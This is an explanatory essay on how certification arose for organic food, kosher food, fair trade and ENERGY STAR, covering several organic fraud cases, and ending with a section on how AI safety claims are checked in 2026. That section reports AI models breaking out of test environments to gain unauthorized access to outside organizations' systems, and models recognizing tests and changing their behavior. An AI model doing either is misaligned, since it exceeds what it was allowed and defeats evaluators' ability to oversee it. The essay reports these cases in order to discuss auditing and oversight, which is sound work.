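Congress ordered national organic standards in 1990, and USDA published its first draft in December 1997. The draft did not rule out genetically modified crops, food irradiated to kill germs, or sewage sludge as fertilizer. USDA received more than 275,000 comments by the end of April 1998. Eight days later the department agreed to keep all three out of organic production, according to the Organic Trade Association's *Implementing The Organic Foods Production Act* (2003).

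That fall USDA asked for views on how closely farmers could confine livestock, which drugs they could give the animals, and whether certifiers could withdraw certificates. It received about 9,000 more comments, published a new draft in March 2000 and issued the final rule that December. The rule became compulsory on October 21, 2002, nine years after the date Congress had set.

The USDA Economic Research Service counted 53 organizations that certified farms in 2000 and 2001, and at least seven of the private ones had stopped by the time the federal organic rule took effect. Some did not want to spend staff time on accreditation, and others thought the rule's limits on advising farmers would hamper their educational work.

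### Who checks the certifiers

USDA leaves routine farm inspections to the certifiers it accredits, which include state agriculture departments, nonprofits and private companies. There were about 80 worldwide in 2017. USDA audits each certifier at the start and in the middle of its five-year accreditation, and reviews its management every year (USDA, *Oversight of Organic Imports*, 2017). An outside panel examines USDA's accreditation records annually.

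These audits can cover only a sample of a certifier's work. In November 2024, two USDA auditors spent four days reviewing more than two and a half years of certification by Quality Assurance International (QAI), a leading certifier. They interviewed staff, read records and watched two farm or company inspections.

Letting clients pick and pay their auditors led to many false reports in Gujarat, but organic certifiers do punish some clients. Between 2012 and 2017, they suspended or revoked the certificates of more than 900 farms and businesses.

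### A yearly inspection

Certification starts with the written plan that the 1990 act requires, now called an organic system plan. The certifier reviews it and sends an inspector, usually giving the farmer days or weeks of notice.

The inspector compares the farm with its plan by walking the fields and their borders, looking in sheds for prohibited chemicals, and reading receipts, harvest records and sales invoices. Before leaving, the inspector goes over any problems with the farmer. The certifier then reads the inspector's report and decides whether the farm keeps its certificate.

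Much of organic certification depends on honest paperwork, because no laboratory test can prove that an ear of corn is organic. A laboratory can detect genetic modification, and it can find pesticide residues, but only if someone takes the sample before the residues wash away. In 2010, USDA's inspector general looked at four certifiers responsible for 5,000 farms and other operations and found that none of them tested for residues.

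Certifiers must now sample 5% of their clients a year, which works out to one test per client every 20 years on average. The results also depend on how the certifier tests. The Washington Post obtained residue results from organic farms in China for an article reprinted by The Bullvine as *The labels said 'organic.'* The certifier Ceres found more than traces of pesticide in 37% of its 232 samples, while its competitor Ecocert found residues in about 1% of 360. Ceres mostly tested leaves, which show pesticide use better than fruit does. Some of the residue probably came from neighboring farms or polluted soil, so 37% is not a fraud rate. But the gap suggests that a farm's chance of passing depends partly on which certifier it hires.

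### The pineapple exporter

Ricardo Rudin Mathieu, a Costa Rican exporter, put labels with the USDA organic seal on boxes of conventionally grown pineapples. He sent more than 400,000 of them to the United States and Canada, according to an investigation by the personal finance company NerdWallet that Q Costa Rica published. The certifier was PrimusLabs, a California company.

Rudin confessed in 2014, but USDA did not penalize him. A year into its three-year investigation, agency managers told Costa Rican officials they did not know whether he was still selling ordinary fruit as organic. A former business partner later sued him, alleging that he had exported another 40,000 ordinary pineapples in 2016 under a different supplier's certificates, which Rudin denied. The alleged method is simple because a certificate describes a farm or company, and nothing on a pineapple links it to the certificate.

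Costa Rican legislators investigated other pineapple exports and reported $6 million in bogus organic fruit. Newsday's *$6 million in bogus organic fruit sold to U.S* reports that they criticized two certifiers, PrimusLabs and the German company Kiwa BCS, for approving pineapples allegedly grown with prohibited chemicals. The USDA closed its own pineapple case.

### Soybeans from Ukraine by way of Turkey

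Kiwa BCS was also the certifier in the best-documented import fraud. DTN's *Organic Import Fraud* (2017) reports that in June 2017 ordinary soybeans sold for $8.68 a bushel and organic ones for $17 to $18. Imports made up nearly 80% of the American organic soybean market.

In 2016 Hakan Organics, a trading company in Dubai, shipped soybeans from Ukraine to Turkey. Ukrainian plant health certificates showed that someone had fumigated the beans with aluminum phosphide, which organic rules prohibit. A related Turkish company, Beyaz Agro, then asked Kiwa BCS for documents to export 16,250 tonnes (36 million pounds) to the United States as organic.

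According to USDA's *Revocation of Certification* (2017), Beyaz Agro left out the Ukrainian papers and sent certificates for organic soybeans from Russia. Three days later its certifier, Kiwa BCS, issued the export documents. The certifier's copies of the invoices described the cargo as organic soybeans, but the versions held by Agropex, the importer in Virginia, said "non-GMO". USDA staff saw the difference when they visited Agropex in March 2017.

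The soybeans had cost about $360 a ton and were selling for almost $600 by the time they reached California, a gain of nearly $4 million on 16,250 tonnes.

USDA was already investigating complaints and had sent Beyaz Agro a formal notice two weeks before The Washington Post made the case public on May 12, 2017. Both the investigation and the article came too late to stop most of the sales. About 21 million pounds had reached farms and mills before officials took samples at the warehouse, four months after the ship arrived.

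Perdue, a large poultry company, had refused 46 million pounds of supposedly organic corn from Hakan the year before because it could not confirm the paperwork, but Hakan kept shipping to the United States.

Beyaz Agro admitted that the soybeans were conventional, and USDA revoked its certificate on June 1, 2017. Hakan Organics blamed its partner, but USDA's *Administrator's Decision* rejected its appeal that July. The two companies had shared a booth at a trade fair, where staff handed out two business cards for the same man, one from each company. Revocation brings a five-year ban. The department could also threaten fines of $11,000 per violation, but it would take about 350 of them to offset the gain on this one cargo.

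Criminal charges became public in January 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Multinational Corporation and Several Individuals Charged with Multimillion-Dollar Organic Grain Fraud Scheme*, the companies and three people shipped five loads of falsely labeled grain between November 2015 and May 2017. Four of the loads sold for about $25 million in total. As of April 2024, the department's case page listed the charges but no verdict.

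### Randy Constant

While the trade worried about Turkish grain, Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain broker, was running a larger fraud. He sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, and over 90% of it was falsely labeled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). The sales totaled at least $142 million. His 2016 sales equaled about 7% of the country's organic corn crop and 8% of its organic soybeans. Most of the grain was fed to chickens and cattle whose meat was sold as organic.

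Constant told buyers that the grain came from his certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri. Some came from other farmers, and some from certified fields that he or his suppliers had sprayed. He also mixed organic and non-organic grain.

*Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), the Associated Press version in Salina Post, reports that the Kansas City Star found signs that the scheme began in 2006 or 2007. In 2007 a Nevada soybean oil producer lost $100,000 when a customer's tests showed that Constant's "organic" soybeans were genetically modified. The company complained to its certifier, the state of Nevada, and never heard back from USDA. Constant stopped selling genetically modified grain as organic, which laboratory tests could detect, but kept selling other non-organic grain as organic, which the tests could not detect.

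QAI certified him for more than a decade. One of its inspectors, Maryann Kohl, knew him from the Missouri Organic Association and was assigned to his farms by chance in 2007 or 2008. She drove hundreds of miles with him to see fields in three states and found nothing wrong. Kohl denies going easy on him, and she may well be right. Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020) describes how he could show inspectors a small, genuine organic farm.

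A competitor noticed that Constant was selling too much grain too cheaply and tipped off the authorities. Federal agents searched his house in June 2017. In August 2019 a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $128 million, though creditors found almost nothing left. Constant killed himself three days after the sentencing. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received sentences of 3 to 24 months and had to forfeit $1 million each.

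### The quantity audit

Constant did not have enough organic land to grow what he sold. A quantity audit, like the rough one that raised suspicions about carrots in 1988, checks for this kind of shortfall. Organic inspectors call it a mass-balance audit, but it is unrelated to fair trade's mass balance rule.

The table shows an audit of an invented farm with 500 certified acres of corn and a yield of 3 tons an acre.

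| Step | Tons |
|---|---|
| Harvest (500 acres × 3 tons) | 1,500 |
| Plus grain left over from last year | 200 |
| Minus grain fed to the farm's animals or lost in storage | 100 |
| Minus grain still in the bins | 150 |
| **Most the farm could have sold** | **1,450** |
| Sold as organic, according to invoices | 2,050 |
| **Unexplained** | **600** |

The farmer would have needed another 200 acres to grow the missing 600 tons. For a grain dealer, the auditor uses the amount of organic grain the dealer bought instead of the harvest.

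Even a crude check of sales against growing capacity would have caught some frauds early. Bernard Saul, an Idaho seed grower, had told state officials that his farm could produce 35,000 to 50,000 pounds of organic alfalfa seed a year. He sold 7 million pounds between 2010 and the fall of 2015, according to the trade newsletter Organic Insider. Six harvests of 50,000 pounds would have yielded 300,000 pounds, so he sold at least 23 times what he could have grown.

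Constant's sales averaged about 1.4 million bushels a year. Growing that much corn at 120 bushels an acre would have taken about 12,000 acres, and soybeans need far more land per bushel. But an auditor can check sales against acreage this way only with records of all the sales. Constant made many of his through his own brokerage, and the rules did not then require brokers to be certified. If the extra grain appears only in a broker's books, the farm's books can look fine.

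The method also misses small frauds. If yields vary by 20% from year to year, a farmer can add 10% of ordinary grain without looking suspicious. Nor can the method show how the crop was grown. Grain from the certified fields that Constant's suppliers sprayed would have passed, because the certified acres existed. So would grain grown from seed treated with prohibited chemicals. Mark Haines, an Iowa farmer who hid his use of such seed from the state, received 33 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*.

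The same arithmetic can be applied to whole countries. Between 2014 and 2016, Turkey's exports of organic corn to the United States rose from 15,000 to 399,000 tonnes. Farmers need three years to convert ordinary land to organic, so it was hard to see where so much new organic corn could have come from. Miles McEvoy, who then ran the National Organic Program, asked a group of American farmers in 2017, "Where are these organic farmers?"

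In December 2016 USDA told certifiers in Turkey and Eastern Europe to carry out unannounced inspections with quantity audits, and to test every shipment of corn bound for the United States. It later added soybeans, wheat and other crops.

### The 2024 enforcement rule

Congress ordered broader changes in the 2018 Farm Bill. USDA published the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule in January 2023, and businesses had to comply from March 19, 2024. Its main requirements are:

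- **More certificates.** Importers, brokers and traders must now be certified. Many had previously handled organic goods without USDA oversight, as the USDA Office of Inspector General (2023) notes. Businesses that only handle sealed retail packages are among the exceptions.
- **Import certificates.** Every organic shipment entering the country needs an electronic certificate that records its origin, quantity and type of product.
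- **Unannounced inspections.** Certifiers must make surprise visits to at least 5% of their clients each year.
- **Tracing.** Yearly inspections must include a quantity audit and an attempt to trace products through the records, from purchase or production to sale.
- **Fraud prevention plans.** Certified businesses must explain how they will keep fraudulent products out of their supply chains.

These rules would have made the Turkish soybean fraud harder. Agropex and the broker that sold its soybeans would both have needed certificates, so an inspector could have read the invoices listing the soybeans as "non-GMO". But the import certificate alone would not have stopped the cargo, because an accredited certifier issues it, and Kiwa BCS issued its documents based on false papers.

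### What the rule has caught

Between March 2024 and early December 2025, USDA's database recorded 302,599 import certificates, about 3,400 a week. Jennifer Tucker, who runs the program, reports in *National Organic Program (NOP) Update* (2026) that 95% of certificates matched the customs filings in 2025. She had earlier cited a similar figure as evidence that the program had closed the gap on imports without certificates. The figure is fair evidence about paperwork, but a fraudulent shipment with consistent papers would also count as a match. A 5% mismatch rate would still mean about 170 mismatches a week.

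The mismatches do give investigators leads. USDA's *Organic Insider* bulletin, which is separate from the trade newsletter of the same name, describes how irregular data exposed two importers of Chinese goods in 2025. One imported plant extracts and juices without certificates and could not verify that they were organic. It reached a settlement with its certifier, and another certifier suspended the supplier. The other imported frozen vegetables without valid certificates and re-exported the noncompliant goods.

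Customs officers and USDA staff also blocked more than 21 tons of pea protein at the port of Long Beach, according to a later issue of the USDA bulletin. One shipment lacked a certified importer and an import certificate, and the other tested positive for a prohibited substance.

The larger result was that 12,000 tonnes of goods, worth about $7.7 million, were diverted from the organic to the conventional market in 2025. That is less than the single cargo of soybeans that reached California in 2016. Nobody knows how much fraudulent grain still arrives, so the small figure could mean that the rule deters cheats or that it misses them. In late 2024, after USDA warned certifiers about possible fraud in soybeans from West Africa, Tucker said the program was "shutting the door" on illegitimate shipments. Roseboro (2024) reported that an organic grain supplier was skeptical.

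The program received 755 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year and imposed more than $845,000 in civil penalties. According to USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025* (2025), a California spice company, Spicely Organics, agreed in May 2025 to pay $290,861, about a third of the total. Civil penalties of this size would not worry someone like Constant, but prison might. Yet a Minnesota farmer, James Wolf, who resold ordinary grain as organic from 2013 to 2021, continued for about two years after Constant was sentenced. Wolf agreed to forfeit all his profits, more than $19.6 million, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Iowa, Minnesota farmers plead guilty in organic fraud schemes* (2023).

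Tucker lists several remaining problems, including certifiers' quantity audits and tracing, gaps in their subcontractors' competence, and incomplete data. About 30% of import certificates come from certifiers outside the USDA system, mostly in the European Union, Canada and Japan, whose organic rules the United States accepts as equivalent. USDA also has trouble enforcing its rules against foreign businesses, and it has fewer people to do all this work. The Cornucopia Institute's *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026) says the long-term effect of low staffing is unclear.

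### Small farmers' objections

Much of the burden of the new checks falls on honest farmers, mainly as time and paperwork. *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (The Organic & Non-GMO Report, 2025) describes concerns that farmers and certifiers raised within the rule's first year. Some of this work is no lighter on a small farm. A grower with 2,000 acres of corn and soybeans has two crops to trace, while a vegetable grower with five acres may have 40. Farms with no more than $5,000 in yearly organic sales remain exempt from certification, but a five-acre vegetable farm can easily sell more than that.

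In *One False Move* (2010), Pasquinelli studied appeals to the National Organic Program and found that most involved procedural failures or prohibited materials. A small farm that has cheated no one can still lose much of its income if it loses its certificate over missing records.

USDA accepts part of this complaint. It is writing a standard organic system plan that certifiers may choose to adopt, and Tucker has said the program wants to cut paperwork for farmers who follow the rules while still catching those who don't. Certifiers could do both by spending less time on farms that sell their own vegetables and more on traders who handle shiploads of grain. In both the pineapple and soybean cases, conventional crops were labeled organic while exporters or traders were handling them.

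Other farmers object to what the standard allows. The law professor Sarah Morath argues in *Regulating Organic* (2023) that large companies can follow every federal rule while ignoring what many buyers think "organic" means. For example, the rules allow growers to sell lettuce grown in water under lamps as organic. Some farmers who grow in soil and keep their animals on pasture have responded by adding their own label, the Real Organic Project. Tighter enforcement doesn't help them because the competitors they complain about already follow the rules.

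## The conditions that brought in outside certification

Organic food took about 30 years to move from relying on the farmer's word to requiring outside inspection. The other three trades made that change in different ways. The table leaves out kosher butchers, whose supervision never became as dependable as that of packaged kosher food.

| | Kosher packaged food | Organic food | Fair trade coffee | ENERGY STAR |
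|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the shift came | From 1923; 475 client companies at the largest agency by 1970 | Voluntary from 1971, compulsory from 2002 | 1988 | 2011 |
| What set it off | National brands wanted kosher customers | Higher prices, rival definitions, false labels | Activists wanted to reach supermarket shoppers | Audits found weak checks as rebates made the label more valuable |
| Who asked for it | Rabbis, who sold the idea to manufacturers | Organic farmers and shops | A priest and a Dutch development worker | Federal auditors, then the agencies themselves |
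| Who wrote the standard | Agencies, interpreting Jewish law | Farmers' groups, later USDA | The label's nonprofit owners | EPA, mostly with DOE's test methods |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The farm or company | The cooperative or trader | The manufacturer |
| What happens to a cheat | Loses the symbol; recalls and public alerts | Loses the certificate; fines, sometimes prison | Small fines, suspension, loss of the certificate | Loses the label |

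The penalties for losing certification differ a lot between labels. A food company that loses the OU symbol can seek certification from a more lenient rabbi, and a dishwasher without ENERGY STAR is still legal to sell. A farmer who loses an organic certificate can't legally call the crop organic unless the farm is small enough to be exempt.

### Seven proposed causes

The next table shows whether each of seven possible causes of the shift applied in each of the four trades. For organic food, "the first scheme" means the voluntary program of 1971.

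| Proposed cause | Kosher packaged food | Organic food | Fair trade coffee | ENERGY STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price premium worth protecting | No, but extra sales | Yes | Came with the label | Mainly rebates and government orders |
| Sales to strangers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public scandal | No | After the first scheme, before the 1990 law | No | After the decision to reform |
| Honest producers seeking protection | Little sign of it | Yes | No | Some complaints about rivals |
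| Standard precise enough to audit | Yes | Came after the first scheme | Yes | Yes, long before |
| Threat or mandate from the state | No | Came after the first scheme | No | Yes, the government owned the label |
| Inspection cheap per unit | Yes | Only on large farms | Only through cooperatives | Yes |

**Sales to strangers** is the only cause with a plain yes in every column. The clearest case is organic food, where shops had to vouch for growers they barely knew. Lee, Hiatt and Lounsbury (2017), in *Market Mediators and the Trade-offs of Legitimacy-Seeking Behaviors in a Nascent Category*, studied the newsletters of California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF). In 1984 some stores were already asking for signed affidavits because stickers were not enough. The next year a retailer wrote that he couldn't rely on "vibes". In 1987, a year before the carrot fraud, 12 of the largest organic retailers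 in the San Francisco Bay Area took out a full-page advertisement in the newsletter, saying they would no longer call produce organic without seeing papers such as the grower's inspection report.

Distance between buyer and seller creates the need for a certifier but doesn't explain why one arrives in a particular decade. New York's kosher shoppers bought from strangers for generations without getting reliable certification, and refrigerators have almost always been sold by strangers.

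**A price premium** did not come with every mark. Each brought its users some commercial gain, but kosher food companies gained customers rather than a higher price. Lytton writes in The American Interest's *Is That Kosher* (2013) that fees run from $2,000 to $100,000 a year and that extra sales more than cover them. He also writes that no major company launches a product in the United States without kosher certification, but this is too broad because pork products can't be kosher. Price premiums also encourage false labeling. Lee and colleagues report that after the Alar scare of 1989, some conventional growers labeled their crops organic to get the higher margins.

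Scandal is a weak explanation for the move to outside certification. New York's kosher poultry trade had bribery, price-fixing and a murder, but lasting certification began with canned beans. The federal agencies had already agreed to tighten ENERGY STAR when the gasoline-powered alarm clock made the news. Organic food is the best evidence that scandal matters. CCOF credits the publicity about the carrots with making California enforce its law, and it received roughly 400 requests for applications in the two months after the Alar story. But scandal sped up a change that farmers had started almost 20 years earlier.

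Honest producers seeking protection drove only one of the four shifts, the one in organic food. Rodale's magazine started the 1971 scheme because conventional farmers were exploiting the vague word "organic". Heinz had no comparable problem with its kosher beans, and the founders of the fair trade label Max Havelaar wanted more companies to join them. Appliance makers did report one another over energy labels, but the government used their complaints instead of outside testing.

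**A precise standard** can develop after inspections begin. CCOF's first rules required at least 3% humus in the soil and limited pesticide residues, but they prohibited "harmful" or "toxic" substances without listing them. The detailed list of materials came later, partly because conventional farmers were joining and needed to know what they could use. With ENERGY STAR, DOE's test methods were already precise enough for an outside laboratory to use, but most products did not need outside testing until 2011.

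**Government pressure** mattered for ENERGY STAR, and it later made organic certification compulsory. Elsewhere, the threat of regulation has sometimes led industries to regulate themselves instead. In *Harnessing Private Regulation*, McAllister (2014) gives the example of Responsible Care, a program of standards that the chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster in India to try to forestall new laws.

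**Cheap inspection** probably affects who gets certified more than whether a trade adopts certification. Inspection costs drove some small organic growers out of California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF), but the program kept growing.

### Claims that stayed with the seller

These conditions were not always enough to bring in outside certification. The EU energy label covers the same kinds of appliances as ENERGY STAR and rests on equally measurable claims, but EU governments chose to test products after they went on sale. In 2017, Sainsbury's replaced Fairtrade with its own label on two teas, although its shoppers were still just as far from the tea growers. The retailer was well known enough to rely on its own name for a few years, but it later returned to outside certifiers.

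The word "natural" on food is a harder test, because many of the supposed causes of outside certification are present. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *What's a 'natural' food?* (2017), 73% of consumers in a Consumer Reports survey looked for the word, and many wrongly thought it ruled out synthetic ingredients. The claim also attracts a lot of bad publicity. Alston & Bird's *For Your Consumption* (2026) counted 56 food and drink lawsuits in January and February 2026, 26 of them about "natural" ingredients. The firm's next count was 31 out of 76 for March and April, so these claims accounted for 43% of the cases over the four months. Law360's *Celestial Seasonings Can't Beat Tea Buyers' 'All Natural' Suit* reports that a Colorado judge let a case go ahead because the two sides disputed the function of citric acid in the tea.

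Sellers still largely decide for themselves what "natural" means. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an informal policy that natural food contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people would not normally expect in it. FDA's *Use of the Term Natural on Food Labeling* states that the policy was not meant to cover pesticides and does not explicitly address processing methods such as pasteurization or irradiation. FDA considered a formal definition but dropped the idea in 1993 because public comments gave it no clear direction, according to Morgan Lewis' *Use of the Term Natural in the Labeling of Human Food Products* (2016). After receiving three petitions to define the word and one to ban it, the agency asked for comments again, but no definition followed the May 2016 deadline. Consumer Reports (2019) urged FDA to use the organic standard as the minimum, which would have given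 inspectors specific requirements to check.

Organic farmers started certifying with a vague standard, so the missing standard may not be the whole explanation. Another difference is that nobody controls the word. A certifier can withhold its own symbol from a dishonest seller but can't stop the seller from printing a common word. The OU, Max Havelaar and the EPA all had symbols they could withhold. Organic farmers had built their trade on a word, and it took a federal law to protect it. New York poultry dealers could likewise go on calling unsealed birds kosher, which helps explain why the Kashruth Association's seal lost most of the market within a few years.

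California is now trying a legal definition followed by a seal for a related claim, that a food is not ultraprocessed. In October 2025 it adopted the first legal definition of ultraprocessed food, according to Covington's *California Passes Bill to Create State Seal for Non-Ultraprocessed Foods* (2026). The definition covers products that contain certain additives, such as colors or stabilizers, and that also either are high in saturated fat, sodium or added sugar or contain a nonnutritive sweetener. On September 28, 2026, the governor signed the law creating a voluntary seal, according to Ataman's *California signs voluntary non-UPF label into law* (2026).

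Food companies will apply to accredited certifiers and renew every three years, under a system modeled on the organic seal. ABC News' *What to know about California's new ultra-processed foods label law* (2026) adds that grocery stores with sales above $10 million must display the certified products in a busy part of the store.

Food Dive reported that private certifiers had already launched similar seals, often with conflicting definitions. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argued that these seals had to compete with meaningless claims and might take years to catch on, and that prominent display would give manufacturers a strong reason to apply. If that is right, California's law has supplied the definition and much of the commercial reward. It is too early to tell whether companies will apply.

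### Three rival explanations

Economists usually explain certification as a market response to missing information. Matus (2010), in *Standardization, Certification, and Labeling*, starts from George Akerlof's paper on used cars, in which the market collapses because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. The same can happen with carrots. Suppose, using invented prices, that shoppers would pay $1.50 for an organic bunch and $1.00 for an ordinary one, and that an organic bunch costs $1.25 to grow and sell. If half the bunches labeled organic are fake and shoppers know it, they will pay $1.25, the average of the two values, and honest growers will only break even. If more are fake, honest growers will lose money and quit, leaving only fakes. With a certifier who can tell the bunches apart, genuine organic ones would sell for $1.50, so honest growers could pay up to 25 cents a bunch for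 the service.

This explains why an honest seller would pay for inspection, but not the long delays. The argument assumes that shoppers know roughly how common the fakes are. People complained of widespread fraud in New York's kosher meat trade for decades, but the trade neither collapsed nor turned to reliable certifiers. Lytton also argues that private certification can succeed where political opposition and small budgets have held back government regulators.

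The sociologist Tim Bartley (2004) gives politics a much larger role in *Certified Globalization*, which looks mainly at forests and clothing factories, where activists were campaigning directly against companies. Environmental groups made forest certification a core project after failing to get a binding international treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Austria restricted imports of tropical timber that year, but other countries challenged the law as a trade barrier. Austria withdrew the law and gave about $1.2 million from the program to the new Forest Stewardship Council. Bartley thinks certification would have spread much less without campaigners and governments, and that companies and some of their critics accepted it as a way to end their fight.

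His account explains well when certification arrives and who gets to write the rules. It fits California's new seal and the organic law, which farmers sought partly because they feared someone else would define "organic". It partly fits fair trade, because campaigners created the label, but they did so to work with coffee companies rather than to end a boycott. It doesn't fit kosher food, where conflict among rabbis, butchers and dealers had wrecked one supervision scheme after another. Kosher certification took hold in packaged food, where there was less to fight over.

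A third explanation is that established producers use certification to keep out competitors. Guthman's *The Polanyian Way* (2007) calls the protection that food labels give "exclusionary" and notes that many commodities have no chance of earning a label. New York's first congregation sought this kind of protection in 1813, when it asked the city for the sole right to seal kosher meat.

Certification barriers can hurt the growers who set them up, as happened at CCOF. Its fees and paperwork put off small growers, one of whom wrote in 1989 that many felt abandoned "by the industry we helped to start". The average certified farm grew from 30 acres in 1986 to 88 in 1991, but the median rose only from 10 to 14, so a few very large farms account for most of the increase in the average. By 1991, 57% of members had belonged for two years or less, and only 2% had joined in the 1970s.

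CCOF had welcomed the newcomers. It allowed limited use of sodium nitrate, a quick source of nitrogen that helped growers supply vegetables in the colder months but that most foreign organic standards banned. It also allowed seed treated with common fungicides so that its growers could compete with those in other states. A group trying to keep rivals out would probably not have made these allowances. A farmer who helped start certification in the Northeast wrote in Common Dreams (2019) that the founders had been naive about people who would cut corners and undersell those who followed the standards.

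Certification often excludes some producers, and Matus warns that it could shut small farmers in poor countries out of world markets. Fairtrade's coffee label, by contrast, keeps out large estates, which are the strongest producers. There is much less evidence that exclusion was the purpose of certification in these four trades.

### Four survivors

Comparing these four trades can show only so much, because all of them still have working labels. Sales to strangers may be just as common among little-documented schemes that failed. Claims that sellers still make without outside certification help a little, but these examples are also too few and too well documented to be representative.

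Four cases can't separate seven causes either, because the causes could be present or absent in 128 combinations and these trades show at most four. Three of the trades sell food or drink, and most of the evidence on three of the four is American. Which causes count also depends on the date chosen for each shift. Rabbi Rosenberg's sales pitch belongs among the causes of kosher certification if the shift is dated to 1950, but it came decades too late if the shift is dated to 1923. A stronger test would follow every claim that sellers printed on their packages in some past year, including those that have since disappeared.

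## AI safety claims and how they are checked in 2026

An AI safety claim is a developer's public statement that an AI system, or the way the developer builds and releases it, keeps some risk below a stated level. Users can judge how well a chatbot writes, but not whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or whether thieves could copy it from the company's servers, so these safety properties are credence attributes. In the United States, a developer can release a model and call it safe without approval from any outside body.

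Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

### What developers claim

Most safety claims about these systems fall into four groups.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Who checks it |
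|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model gives little useful help to someone making a weapon | The developer, plus government institutes and independent evaluators for some models |
| Safety framework | The company will add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of danger | Mostly the developer, which decides whether a model has reached that level |
| Security | Thieves would find it hard to copy the model | The developer, plus security testers and certifiers that it hires |
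| Management | The company has a working process for finding and reducing risks | A certifier, if the company applies for a certificate |

Developers publish their test results in system cards, long documents released with a new model. The cards often also cite outside tests, but the developer chooses what goes into them.

Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are promises about the future. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had written the threshold, run the tests and decided what the results meant. The decision went against its commercial interest, which makes it more believable, but Anthropic would also have made any decision to release the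 model with weaker safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues see a conflict of interest here, because the developer also wants to release its model before its rivals do. Managers may press a safety team to test less or approve a model early to meet a deadline.

### Three incidents, then four

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

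Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. It chose an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. The agent missed some of the tests in which the model had internet access.

Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company reported it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

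It also searched 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have done so without METR's review to prepare for. The new count is much better supported than the old one, but it came from Anthropic's own search, with one of its own models as the reviewer. To confirm the count, an outsider would need the transcripts, or a sample of them that Anthropic had not picked, and only Anthropic can provide either.

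Outside involvement also brings risks. All four incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude was told in these tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5.

### Who tests the models, and on what terms

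The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, both have found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside tests can help, but it reveals less about problems that developers chose not to fix, because those are less likely to become public.

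The US government expanded its testing in 2026 after President Trump signed an executive order on June 2. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both called the order an important step. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the resulting program, which the White House reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. The threshold for the program is classified, so outsiders can't tell which eligible models a company didn't submit.

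Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research rely on private contracts with developers. Brundage and colleagues write that the terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. An ENERGY STAR certifier can test a dishwasher taken from a shop, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to look inside a closed model.

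Most outside assessments avoid this problem by using only public information and products that anyone can use, so they can't cover models that are not on general sale. When Trump signed his order in June, Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected partners, including large technology companies and banks, and had just added 150 organizations to the group. Developers also use some models only internally.

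Even a tester with good access may get misleading results, because advanced models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, 2026). A refrigerator with rigged controls poses a similar problem, but an engineer has to rig it. The same paper reports METR's view that testing a model's abilities before release is no longer enough on its own.

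Test results also go out of date, because a developer can change the model, its instructions or the software around it after a test. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

On September 29, six companies promised more outside checks. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document described in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of control:

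- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of the above.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, so for now the firms being audited will help decide what auditors should check.

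### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Third-party certification does exist for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to manage its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets the requirements. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited audit firm, had certified it under the standard.

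The company decides which products or departments the certificate will cover. It then assesses the risks and chooses controls to deal with them, using a list in the standard and justifying any it leaves out. The certifier reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether practice matches the documents. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

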